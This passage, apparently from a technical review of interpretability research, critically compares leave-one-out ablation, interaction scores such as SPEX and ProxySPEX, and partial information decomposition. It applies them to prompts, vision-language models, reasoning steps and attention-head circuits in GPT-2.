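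Pair scores can also miss joint dependencies, because a positive interaction in one background can cancel a negative one in another. Aghilar and colleagues proved that pair scores can't represent the parity of three inputs. Larger groups require more scores, and standard software can handle only about 20 inputs.

### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended interaction scores to about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions are strong. Their method uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of inputs. Let x be +1 for an input that is present and −1 for one that is missing. If two passages are copies and the model needs either of them, the output is

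f = 3/4 + x1/4 + x2/4 − x1x2/4

This gives 1 when at least one passage is present and 0 when both are missing. With 1,000 inputs there are 2^1000 possible terms, and SPEX finds the large ones as follows:

1. It chooses eight random groups of inputs and combines them in all 256 ways to make 256 masks, each of which specifies which inputs to hide. It runs the model on every mask. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each of which adds up many terms that these masks can't distinguish. Since few terms are large, most totals contain at most one large term.
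2. To identify that term, it repeats the 256 runs with certain inputs flipped, so that hidden ones become visible and visible ones hidden. A flip reverses the sign of the term x2x5 if it includes input 2 or input 5, but not if it includes both. The pattern of sign changes over many flips therefore reveals which inputs are in the term. SPEX takes its flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that engineers use to locate corrupted bits in a message. With 1,000 inputs, about 50 flips are enough to identify any group of up to five.
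3. It does all this with three different sets of random groups. Once it has identified a term in one set, it uses that term to help separate totals that contain several large terms, and repeats until it finds no more.
4. The terms it has found make a short formula that predicts the output for any mask. Interaction scores follow from the formula.

For 1,000 inputs this takes about 3 × 256 × 50 = 38,400 runs. Testing every group of up to five inputs separately would take more than 8 trillion runs, while leave-one-out would take only 1,001.

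Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. They hid random sets of words or sentences and measured how well each method's formula predicted the model's output. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score inputs one at a time. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

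They also used SPEX to investigate why GPT-4o mini failed a modified version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle. In this version, the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP, which uses Shapley values, attributed the error to the word "trolley", which appears twice. SPEX found an interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

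The one-input methods in these tests were LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values. LIME fits a weighted sum of inputs to the model's output on masked versions of the prompt. Plain leave-one-out was not among them, and it behaves differently. In the film example, Shapley and Banzhaf values detect all four passages and leave-one-out detects none. The opposite can also happen. In "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting either "never" or "fails" can turn praise into criticism, while deleting both restores the praise. In an idealised version of this sentence, the output is

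f = 1/2 + x1x2/2

Both words have a leave-one-out score of 1, the maximum, but their Shapley and Banzhaf values are zero because the effects of adding a word cancel. SPEX's advantage over Shapley and Banzhaf values is therefore only indirect evidence about leave-one-out.

### ProxySPEX and first-order traces

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold for the same accuracy. It runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, to predict the output. It then converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were usually enough. Total time fell only three- to fivefold.

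ProxySPEX still needs many more model runs than leave-one-out. The accuracy tests used between 2n log2(n) and 8n log2(n) runs, which is about 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review. Its predictions were roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than those of LASSO, a linear regression that sets most weights to zero. With the same number of runs, removing the groups of inputs ProxySPEX chose also changed the output more than removing the groups LASSO chose. This second comparison is closer to what an auditor needs, but the study didn't include leave-one-out either.

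The method relies on strong interactions usually containing strong smaller ones. To check this, Butler and colleagues used SPEX on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They listed the largest Fourier terms for each sample. For every group of inputs on the list, they calculated the share of its subgroups with one fewer member that were also listed. This share averaged over 80%.

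That average makes the pattern look stronger than it is. In their example, the list contains the constant term, {1}, {2} and {13}, and the rate is 7/8. The constant counts as 100% by convention. Single inputs also count as 100%, because the only smaller group is the empty one, which stands for the constant. The only interaction, {13}, has one of its two members on the list, so its rate is 50%. If half the terms on a list are single inputs, the overall rate reaches 80% when the rate among interactions is only 60%.

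The finding still suggests that most strong interactions in these two tasks involve inputs with some effect of their own. But that effect is an average over random masks, and leave-one-out can miss a joint dependency even when its inputs have such effects. In the formula for two copies, every possible smaller term is present, so the rate is 100%. Yet when passage 2 is present, deleting passage 1 changes the term x1/4 by 1/2 and the term −x1x2/4 by the opposite amount, so the leave-one-out score is zero. In the formula for "never fails", neither word has a term of its own, but leave-one-out detects both. A high rate is therefore encouraging for methods that average over many masks, but it doesn't show whether leave-one-out will work.

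Decision trees also have difficulty with "never fails". A tree usually chooses its first split by how much one input changes the average output, and here neither word changes it. ProxySPEX might therefore miss such a pair, although SPEX could find it. An auditor who uses ProxySPEX should also run leave-one-out, which detects this kind of dependency and takes little compute by comparison.

### The chest X-ray test

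Aghilar and colleagues tested Stochastic Hi-Fi, which finds an input's smallest and largest effects across many contexts, on a neural network that detects disease in chest X-rays. They used 880 images in which the diseased area was marked, divided each image into 196 patches, and sampled combinations of patches in 1,000 steps. The deletion score measures how high the network's output stays as patches are removed, starting with the most important, so lower is better. The other two measures compare the explanation with the marked area, and higher is better.

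| Method | Deletion score | Most important point inside the marked area | Overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.134 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.294 | 0.335 | 0.114 |
| Random ranking | 0.309 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| Plain gradients | 0.315 | 0.433 | 0.145 |
| GradCAM | 0.332 | 0.268 | 0.142 |

The paper emphasises Stochastic Hi-Fi's improvement over GradCAM, a popular method that uses the network's internal gradients to highlight areas of an image. GradCAM is a weak baseline because its deletion score was worse than that of a random ranking. The improvement over integrated gradients, the best of the other methods, is 0.025. The location results were mixed. The difference from GradCAM in the most important point could be due to chance, and Stochastic Hi-Fi had slightly less overlap with the marked area. Plain gradients did best on both location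 measures.

The comparison didn't include leave-one-out masking, which would have taken 197 runs per image, so it can't show whether testing patches in many contexts found anything that masking one patch at a time would have missed. A method can also get a good deletion score by ranking patches well, without correctly identifying which patches work together.

### Unnatural inputs

Removing inputs can produce text or images unlike anything the model normally receives, and the output may change for that reason. The random ranking's good deletion score is consistent with this, since damage almost anywhere in an X-ray might lower the network's output.

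The problem is more serious for methods that use random masks. A random mask hides about half the inputs, so a 1,000-word text loses around 500 words and almost never fewer than 450. SPEX fits its formula to these fragments and the accuracy test also uses them, so the formula can predict the model's response to fragments very well and still be wrong about the intact text. Leave-one-out keeps the prompt much closer to normal. Hiding whole passages is also safer than hiding words, because the remaining sentences still make sense.

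Random masks are also poor at detecting heavily repeated information. If a prompt repeats an instruction c times, one copy matters only when all the others are missing, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2^(c−1). With ten copies, that is about 0.002, which is hard to distinguish from noise, while the Shapley value would be 1/10. Deleting all ten copies together would reveal the dependency immediately, but the auditor would first have to recognise them as copies.

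The way a method removes text matters too. AttriBoT deletes it, so removing "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. SPEX replaces the text with a placeholder, but a model may guess the missing word. Liaw and colleagues reduce the model's attention to the text. They note that there is no agreed way to remove text partially, and that some ways lack the mathematical property their guarantee requires.

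Scores based on the answer's log-probability can mislead even when the shortened prompt reads naturally, because they measure how likely the model is to repeat its original wording. A score can be high because the model would now express the same fact differently. An auditor can check important results by having the model write a new answer to the shortened prompt and judging whether that answer is still correct. Trinh and colleagues recommend measuring correctness for a similar reason.

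### What PID would add

PID needs a population of cases, and one prompt is a single case. An auditor could create a population by hiding passages at random, with the presence of each passage as a source and the output as the target. For two passages, compare a model that needs either one with a model that needs both:

| Measure | Either passage is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score at the full prompt | 0 | 1 |
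| Interaction score | −1 | 1 |
| Mutual information of one passage with the output | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Conditional mutual information given the other passage | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

The two rules are OR and AND, and swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns each into the other. Any PID that is unaffected by renaming values therefore gives them the same atoms, even though either passage is enough under OR, while both are needed under AND. The interaction score distinguishes the two rules because it has opposite signs for them.

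A pointwise PID of the full prompt can also distinguish the two cases. Under Finn and Lizier's definition, the passages have 0.415 bits of redundancy and no synergy when either is enough, and 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy when both are necessary. The auditor would still need to run the model on the same masks, and the interaction score is easier to explain.

An advantage of PID over interaction scores on masked prompts is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the output. Suppose deleting either of two passages halves the probability of the answer, and deleting both cuts it to a quarter. The interaction is zero on a logarithmic scale, but if the probability starts at 1, the interaction in probabilities is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. Mutual information is the same on both scales, so PID doesn't require choosing between them, though it does require choosing a redundancy measure.

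PID can also work from many ordinary prompts without deleting anything, which avoids unnatural inputs. It could measure how much the contents of two passages overlap across those prompts, but, as with the lender's records, it couldn't establish which of two matching passages the model used. Interaction scores are the better choice for an auditor who can rerun the model and wants to explain a particular answer, because they come from changing the model's input. SPEX can identify the members of a group among 1,000 inputs.

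## Decomposing the information between inputs and outputs of large models

Most researchers who apply PID to a large model group its inputs into two sources. Vision-language models suit this approach because the image and the text are natural sources. With two sources and no negative atoms, any synergy counts toward both leave-one-out scores, so all PID can add is a split of each score into unique information and synergy.

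### Images and questions

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) studied 26 models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The target was the option a model chose in a multiple-choice question, whether or not it was correct. The sources were the image and the text, each reduced to the average of its embeddings (lists of numbers that represent pieces of text or image inside the model). They used Bertschinger and colleagues' definition and the BATCH estimator, which they trained on three quarters of each dataset's questions. They computed the atoms on the remaining 500 to 1,083 questions per dataset.

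To measure what the text contributes alone, they reran each model with random noise in place of the image's embeddings. To measure what the image contributes alone, they replaced the text's embeddings instead. Records of the models' inputs and answers would not have been enough, because almost every question in such a dataset is unique. The text would therefore seem to determine the answer even if the model relied entirely on the image.

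Redundancy and vision-unique information were mostly small. Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a photograph. It was lower on Reefknot, which asks how objects relate to each other, and on PMC-VQA, which uses medical images. Language-unique information was higher on those two. These are the values for four of the models, in bits:

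| Model | Synergy on MMBench | Language-unique information on PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.112 | 0.665 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.088 | 0.893 |
| Cambrian-34B | 0.630 | 0.698 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.167 | 1.864 |

Xiu and colleagues classify the Qwen family as "fusion-centric" and the Gemma3 and Cambrian families as "language-centric". Gemma3-4B fits this classification well, but Cambrian-34B fits it less well because its language-unique information on medical questions falls between the values for the two Qwen models.

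Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate. Across the 26 models, the correlation was 0.75 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.43 on PMC-VQA and 0.36 on Reefknot, where it could be chance. This pattern doesn't depend on how redundancy is defined. Synergy minus redundancy is the same under every definition, and its correlations with accuracy were 0.76, 0.70, 0.59 and 0.35 on the same benchmarks, in the same order.

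As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured how much accuracy fell. The drop correlated with synergy at 0.81 on MMBench, 0.74 on POPE, and 0.46 and 0.40 on the other two datasets. These correlations support their ranking of the models, but they are weak evidence that the information is synergistic, because removing the image would also destroy any vision-unique information. Models with higher synergy also tended to be more accurate, so they had more accuracy to lose.

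Leave-one-out would have shown nearly the same thing. Vision-unique information was small, so the image's leave-one-out score in bits is close to the synergy. The text's standalone score is close to the language-unique information, except on POPE, where redundancy was substantial. An analyst could therefore estimate both of the study's main quantities from the model's predictions with both inputs and with the text alone, without computing the decomposition.

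An example from Xiu and colleagues shows what dividing information into atoms can add. When asked to identify Massachusetts on a map, Gemma3 favoured Vermont from the text alone and answered correctly once it had the image. The Qwen models' answers had high synergy, while Gemma3's had none. Removing the image would reveal that Gemma3 needed it, but not this difference in synergy. However, whether correcting a wrong guess counts as "unique" or "synergistic" depends on the definition, and Xiu and colleagues tried only one.

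They didn't try a second estimator either, although BATCH had greatly underestimated synergy in Zhao and colleagues' synthetic test. The robustness checks covered three ways of summarising the embeddings and three confidence thresholds. Changing the summary left the Qwen models' synergy identical to three decimal places. That is reassuring about the choice of summary, but it also suggests that the embeddings hardly affect the calculation and that the result depends almost entirely on the model's predictions.

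### Synergy during training

Xiu and colleagues also retrained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and measured the atoms at eight points during training. Synergy and language-unique information stayed low in the first stage, which adjusts only the component that converts image embeddings into a form the language model can use. Both rose in the second stage, visual instruction tuning, which trains the language model on questions about images. Synergy became the largest atom in the 7-billion-parameter model, and language-unique information became the largest in the 13-billion-parameter model.

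They conclude that models learn to combine images and text mainly in the second stage. But the low values in the first stage may come from the method itself. When a model gave little probability to any of the listed options, the method replaced its prediction with an even spread over them, which carries no information. A model that had not yet learned to answer with an option letter would then score close to zero on everything. The low language-unique information also suggests this explanation, because the language model already had plenty of knowledge before this training began.

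### Other ways to divide image and text

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They used six types of question about photographs, with at least 900 questions of each type, all of which the model had answered correctly. Their target was the model's score for the correct answer. At the last layer, language-unique information made up about 82% of the total on average. They report synergy below 2% in the abstract, but the values they list work out at 2.5% to 11%, depending on the type of question.

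The difference in source variables probably explains much of the disagreement. For the language source, Xiu and colleagues used the text before the model had combined it with the image. Wu and colleagues used the model's internal state, averaged over the positions of the question's words. By the last layer, that state can include information from the image. The same use of an image could therefore count as synergy in the first study and as language-unique information in the second. The datasets, targets, definitions and estimators also differ, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

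Wu and colleagues believe that the model translates visual evidence into language. To test this, they blocked the connections that carry information from the image to the question's words in LLaVA-1.6, a similar model. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and total information would all rise, and this happened for two of the six question types. But if the language-unique information had consisted largely of translated visual evidence, it should have fallen sharply, and it changed by between −3% and +10%. They attribute the increases to compensation by the model, which is possible, but the result counts against their account at least as much as it supports it.

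Their estimates have other problems. The total information averaged 22 bits. Under the formula they give for two Gaussian variables, that would leave only about 4 parts in 10^14 of the variance unexplained, which is implausibly exact. They also define redundancy as the smaller of the two standalone scores, which leaves the weaker source with no unique information, yet they report unique information for both sources in five of the six question types. They advise caution about the absolute values, and the percentages should be treated with the same caution. Their synergy is the smaller leave-one-out score, as in Gaussian PID for a single-number target.

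*GeoPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another definition of synergy. It divides a model's internal representation into directions that images and text share, directions that only one of them uses, and the remainder, then measures how much information each part carries about the correct answer. Synergy is the information in the remainder when the model gets the right image, minus the information there when it gets an image from another question. Swapping images this way is the permutation form of leave-one-out, so this synergy is a leave-one-out score for the image, restricted to the remainder.

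That may be why it doesn't separate questions that need joint evidence from those that need only the picture. Across 22 models and 11 benchmarks, with samples of 40 questions, average synergy was 3.55 times the total information for the first group, 3.56 times for the second, and 2.24 times for questions that the text alone could answer. The parts add up to between 4.5 and 6 times the total, so this is not a PID in the strict sense.

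Kim and colleagues also strengthened the image-only directions while the models were running, which raised accuracy by an average of 7.63% relative to its starting level. Three models from one family, ViGoRL, account for most of this gain. When a fixed rule set the strength, those three gained 22 to 45 percentage points on average, and none of the other 19 gained more than 3.4. Because the experiment changes the model and measures the result, it is good evidence that these directions matter in some models, but it tests vision-unique information rather than synergy.

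### Steps in written reasoning

PID can also take the parts of a written solution as its sources. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use the current step as one source, all the earlier steps as the other, and the final answer as the target. In one example, the problem is to find 3x + 2y, and the first step gives 3x and the second gives 2y. The two steps determine the answer only when taken together. They therefore take synergy as a sign that steps supply complementary parts of an answer, and redundancy as a sign that a step repeats earlier work.

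A single solution is only one case, so they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times, changing the numbers but keeping the steps. A small language model converted the texts into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into ten groups. The CVX solver then computed the atoms using Bertschinger and colleagues' definition.

To test the method, they inserted errors into one step of 500 versions of the arithmetic problem and left the final answer correct. As errors became more common, both synergy and the faulty step's unique information fell. A sound measure should behave this way, but the faulty step's leave-one-out score is the sum of those two atoms, so it must have fallen too.

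The test also doesn't show whether a model used the step to reach its answer, because Halder and colleagues edited the written steps without having the model continue from them. The atoms would be the same even if the written calculation had no influence on the model's answer. To find out, an auditor would have to change a step and have the model redo the rest of the solution from there.

The paper's main application of PID is finding repetitive steps. The method flags a step when its redundancy exceeds a constant times the larger of its unique information and its synergy. On a benchmark with labelled redundant steps, this was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for text similarity and 48.4% for a measure of how much information each step adds, which is similar in idea to leave-one-out. This is some evidence that PID helps with this task, though 61.9% is too low for an auditor to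 trust any single flag.

Distinguishing a purely repetitive step from an irrelevant one doesn't require PID. Both have a leave-one-out score of zero, but only the repetitive step has a positive standalone score.

For partly repetitive steps, the clustering can change the atoms enough to change the flag. Halder and colleagues recomputed one problem with more clusters. With ten clusters and their constant of 1.25, the fifth step scores 0.628 − 1.25 × 0.382 = 0.151, so they flag it as repetitive. With twenty clusters, it scores 0.699 − 1.25 × 0.565 = −0.008, so the flag disappears. At the fourth step, the same change raised synergy from 0.118 to 0.335. They describe the overall trends as stable, which is fair for the ranking of the atoms but not for the flag.

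Small samples are also a concern. Ten clusters for each source make 100 combinations, but most problems had at most 50 versions. If the combinations were equally common, about 61% of 50 versions would each be the only one with its combination, which is enough to create a lot of false information. Real steps are related, so they fill fewer combinations, but it would take a shuffle test to show how much of the synergy is real.

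Halder and colleagues also count the flagged steps in each solution. On a set of school mathematics problems, this count correlated with solution length at 0.73 to 0.95 in three models. Some of this correlation arises because longer solutions usually have more steps to flag. Training another model on solutions with fewer flags made its answers shorter with little loss of accuracy, but choosing the shorter solutions for training might have had the same effect.

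### Synergy in the representations and interaction in the predictor

*InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports both synergy and an interaction score for the same training method. The method trains models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text, and hides random parts of each so that the model can't rely mainly on one. In a synthetic test where the label depended on the texture of one image and the colour of another, InfMasking raised accuracy from 71.4% to 77.0% (guessing would give 50%).

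For real data, they used Liang and colleagues' method to estimate synergy as Bertschinger and colleagues define it. The sources were the model's separate representations of each kind of data, before it combines them, and the target was the correct label. The interaction score, InterSHAP, is instead computed by running the trained model with some kinds of data removed. It is the share of the model's behaviour that Shapley interaction scores attribute to combinations of these kinds of data.

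Two datasets have both measures: UR-FUNNY, for detecting humour, and MAMI, for detecting hateful memes.

| Dataset | Synergy without InfMasking | Synergy with it | InterSHAP without it | InterSHAP with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-FUNNY | 0.036 nats | 0.047 nats | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| MAMI | 0.073 nats | 0.087 nats | 3.8% | 6.7% |

Synergy rose by 30% on one dataset and 18% on the other, while InterSHAP rose by about 75% on both. The evidence for a rise in InterSHAP is also stronger. On MAMI, the increase in synergy was smaller than the baseline's variation between training runs, whereas the increase in InterSHAP was statistically significant over eight runs.

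There is no reason to expect closer agreement, because synergy measures what a predictor could gain by combining the representations, while InterSHAP measures how much this particular predictor combines them. Suppose a meme is hateful exactly when its picture and caption clash, which is an XOR rule. If the representations preserve the relevant fact from each, they have 1 bit of synergy about the label, even if the final predictor reads only the caption and so has no interaction. Conversely, there is interaction without synergy if a predictor multiplies a signal from the picture by one from the caption when the caption alone determines the correct label. An auditor usually wants to know what the predictor does with the representations, which makes InterSHAP the more relevant measure.

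InterSHAP can also miss joint dependencies. According to the formula that Wen and colleagues give, it averages interactions over all cases before discarding their signs. Under a balanced XOR rule, the interactions raise the probability of "hateful" for half the memes and lower it for the other half. If InterSHAP is computed from that probability alone, the interactions cancel in the average.

Leave-one-out also detected the change on MAMI. Without InfMasking, removing the text didn't hurt the model's accuracy, which went from 63.4% to 64.9%. With InfMasking, removing the text lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 61.5%. The model with InfMasking therefore relies more on the text, but we can't tell from these figures how much of that reliance is joint with the image.

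### What the blocks hide

Using only two blocks makes any dependency inside one of them look like unique information. In the earlier example, an assistant needed two facts about a film, and the prompt had two passages for each fact. If the prompt also included an irrelevant photograph, a PID with image and text as sources would report 1 bit of language-unique information. It would not show that the answer takes two facts, or that each passage has a substitute. Similarly, if a model has to compare two patches of an image, that dependency would look like image-unique information.

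Averaging the embeddings also loses information. "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?" contain the same words, so their word embeddings have the same average, even though the correct answers are opposite. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 embeddings, and their average doesn't show which of them mattered.

Smaller blocks would make the computation harder, and they would also violate a more basic requirement of PID, that each source mean the same thing in every case. The whole image and the whole question meet this requirement, but the fortieth patch may show a cup in one photograph and sky in the next, and the fifth word of a question has no fixed role. Halder and colleagues solved this problem for reasoning steps by generating versions with the same structure. An auditor could do the same for words by writing a question with a few blanks, filling them in many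 ways, and treating each blank as a source. The results would apply only to that template, and the number of atoms would grow rapidly with each added blank, which using two blocks was meant to avoid.

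## Attention heads and other internal parts

A neural network computes in layers, and each part's output is an input to later parts. An auditor can therefore test which internal parts the answer depends on, and which matter only in combination, as earlier sections did for the model's inputs. In language models, these parts are often attention heads. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. GPT-2 small, which many of these studies use, has 144 heads in 12 layers. Ablating one head while the other 143 keep working is leave-one-out, so if two heads do the same job, ablating either one alone may change nothing.

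### Corrupting a working run and restoring a broken one

A circuit is the set of parts and connections that performs most of a network's computation for some task. One standard task is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Researchers also prepare a corrupted prompt that replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so the sentence no longer implies that the answer is "Mary".

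With the two prompts, a researcher can test any connection in two ways. The first is to run the original prompt but replace the connection's activity with its activity from the corrupted prompt, which gives what this report calls the leave-one-out score. The second is to run the corrupted prompt but restore the connection's original activity, which gives what this report calls the standalone score.

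In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out what each test can find. They describe three ways connections combine at the part that receives them. An AND gate needs all its connections, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER gate sums their effects. To illustrate, they built a tiny transformer in which two heads each send a signal of 1, except in the ADDER, where one head sends 1.5. In the table, x is the sum of the arriving signals.

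| Gate | Output | Fall when one signal goes missing | Rise when one signal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Corrupting and restoring both find every connection of ADDER gates. Corrupting also finds every connection of AND gates but can miss those of OR gates, while restoring does the reverse. Researchers therefore need both tests, and can also compare the results to identify the type of gate, but most methods for finding circuits use only corrupting.

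How those methods handle an OR gate depends on whether they restore each connection before testing the next. EAP estimates each connection's effect with all the others intact, so it misses both sides of the gate. ACDC tests connections in turn and leaves the unimportant ones corrupted. It discards the first side of the gate, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, also keeps only one side, because the other would make the circuit larger without making it better.

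Which side survives depends on the search order or on random starting values, so repeated runs produce different circuits. Chen and colleagues measured this by finding 30 circuits with different random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, pairs found by corrupting alone differed by more connections on average than pairs found with both tests. The difference was 22 for ACDC, 90 for EdgePruning and 5 for EAP.

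They also checked the gate labels by ablating one or two connections into the same part of GPT-2. In AND gates, losing one connection did about as much damage as losing two. In OR gates, losing one did little damage. In ADDER gates, losing two did much more damage than losing one. The single ablations are weak evidence because the labels came from single-connection tests, but the double ablations are a real check. The roles of the heads also fit the labels. OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, while AND gates usually joined heads with different jobs.

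The analysis assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, and it can fail when one gate feeds another. For example, an output might require (connection 1 or 2) and (connection 3 or 4). Corrupting any one connection doesn't change the output, and neither does restoring any one when all four are corrupted, as with the prompt that had two copies of each fact about a film.

A search like ACDC's does better because its changes accumulate, but it still gives wrong results. When it corrupts connections in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it keeps 2 and 4. When it restores them in the same order, it keeps 3 and 4. Both searches miss connection 1, and the rule labels connection 2 an AND, connection 3 an OR and connection 4 an ADDER, although all four connections have the same role.

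### Adding up the damage from ablations

Researchers can also look for joint dependencies by comparing the damage from removing several parts together with the summed damage from removing each one alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this with Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity data from about 100 million individual cells. The parts were features from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands.

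Kendiukhov first removed each of 4,065 features in one layer individually and found 1,393,850 sizeable effects on features in three later layers. Leave-one-out detected at least one such effect for all but eight of the removed features. The same 4,065 features form about 11 billion triples, so joint tests have to be selective.

For the joint tests, Kendiukhov chose eight triples of features from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the triples, all three features were linked to the same biological process. He ablated the features singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured the effects on features in layer 17. Of 5,000 results, 94.1% were subadditive, meaning the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects. Another 5.8% were additive, and 0.14% (seven results) were superadditive. Removing all three features of a same-process triple had, on average, 0.59 times the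 summed effect of removing each one alone. An earlier study found a ratio of 0.74 for pairs.

Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no gates that need several of these features at once. The logic gates suggest a different reading:

| How three parts combine | Removing any one | Removing all three | Joint effect / sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: any one is enough | 0 | 1 | No limit (superadditive) |
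| ADDER: effects sum | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| AND: all are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Chain: each passes a signal to the next | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Parts that can replace one another give superadditive results, because the damage appears only when the last copy goes. That is the pattern Kendiukhov almost never saw. Subadditive results are what AND gates produce, and also what chains produce. A chain is quite likely here, since each triple took its features from successive layers. (Interaction scores for prompts have the opposite sign, negative for copies, because they count what each passage adds rather than what its removal takes away.)

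The measure may also contribute to the apparent subadditivity, because it divides each average change by the spread of the feature's activity. If ablation widened that spread, additive effects could look subadditive. The safest conclusion is that full substitutes were rare in these eight triples, which mildly favors leave-one-out and is close to the opposite of massive redundancy.

### Ten heads in GPT-2

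A researcher can test every combination of parts when there are few enough. Aghilar and colleagues did so for ten GPT-2 heads on the Mary and John task, using Stochastic Hi-Fi, their method for finding an input's smallest and largest effects across contexts. For each of the 1,024 subsets, they kept the heads in it working and replaced the outputs of the rest of the ten with average values. They then measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model was to choose the right name than the wrong one. The experiment took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor.

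The paper reports that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 (9.9 means head 9 of layer 9) show almost no effect when tested singly but make large joint contributions. It calls its single-head score activation patching and describes the method as an extension of leave-one-covariate-out. But the formula in its appendix subtracts the loss with only one of the ten heads working from the loss with none of them working. The score therefore measures each head on its own and doesn't directly show what leave-one-out would miss.

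The tables give no leave-one-out scores. They do limit them, because a head's leave-one-out score must lie between its smallest and largest gain in any context:

| Head | Standalone score | Synergy | Possible leave-one-out scores | Standalone score in a 26-head test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | −0.052 | 0.586 | −0.271 to 0.534 | −0.525 |
| 10.0 | −0.235 | 1.018 | −0.245 to 0.783 | −0.616 |
| 4.11 | −0.020 | 0.461 | −0.041 to 0.441 | 0.069 |

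Leave-one-out might have found all three heads or none. If the heads matter because they work only in combination with others, as in an AND gate, leave-one-out would find them easily.

Head 10.0 doesn't belong on the list anyway, because its standalone score of −0.235 is larger in magnitude than the 0.222 of head 7.3, which isn't considered invisible. The negative score means that head 10.0 alone pushes the model towards the wrong name. Earlier research identified it as a name mover, a head that copies a name into the answer. Other heads steer name movers away from the repeated name, and without them head 10.0 probably copies "John" as readily as "Mary".

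The list also depends on how many heads the test includes. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, head 9.9's standalone score became strongly negative, and only 4.11 stayed close to zero. Head 8.6, which had the highest score of the original ten, fell from 0.467 to 0.017. A standalone score depends on which heads are missing, and the larger test increased the number missing from ten to 26.

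Some of the redundancy figures also need careful interpretation. Head 9.6 has a redundancy of 1.368 but a standalone score of 0.153, so it can't be sharing 1.368 units of useful information with other heads. The method calculates redundancy by subtracting a head's smallest gain from its standalone score. This head's smallest gain is −1.214, so most of its redundancy figure comes from one context in which the head hurts performance.

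The results for pairs are more useful. Induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text, were synergistic with the heads that suppress the repeated name in both the ten-head and 26-head tests. The results were less clear for heads with the same role. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that these pairs would be mainly redundant and concluded that they were, but their ten-head figures show more synergy than redundancy, by 0.272 to 0.165 for name movers and 0.200 to 0.039 for the suppressing heads. With 26 heads, the two were nearly equal. This experiment therefore only weakly supports Chen and colleagues' finding that OR gates join heads with the same role.

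Testing every subset becomes impractical soon after this, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Methods that search for a few strong interactions, such as ProxySPEX, could treat heads as inputs instead.

### A synergistic core in recorded activity

Other researchers avoid the search by recording what the parts do during normal use and decomposing the information in the recordings. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied to language models a method that neuroscientists had used on brain scans. It works as follows:

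1. The model writes 100-token responses to prompts that range from grammar correction to creative writing.
2. At every token, the researchers record one number for each head, the length of its output vector. This measures how active the head is but not what it is signalling.
3. For each pair of heads, they decompose the information that the two current activity levels carry about the same two levels at the next token.
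4. They average each head's synergy over all its pairs, do the same for redundancy, and rank the heads on both. The difference between the two ranks places each head on a scale from most redundant to most synergistic.

Step 3 uses an extension of PID called integrated information decomposition, which has two targets as well as two sources and therefore 16 atoms. The study uses two of these atoms. One is redundancy that remains redundancy at the next token, as when two heads carry the same lasting signal. The other is synergy that remains synergy. For example, two heads might each switch between high and low activity at random, while whether they match stays fixed throughout a response. Neither head's level predicts anything alone, but together they predict whether the next pair of levels will match.

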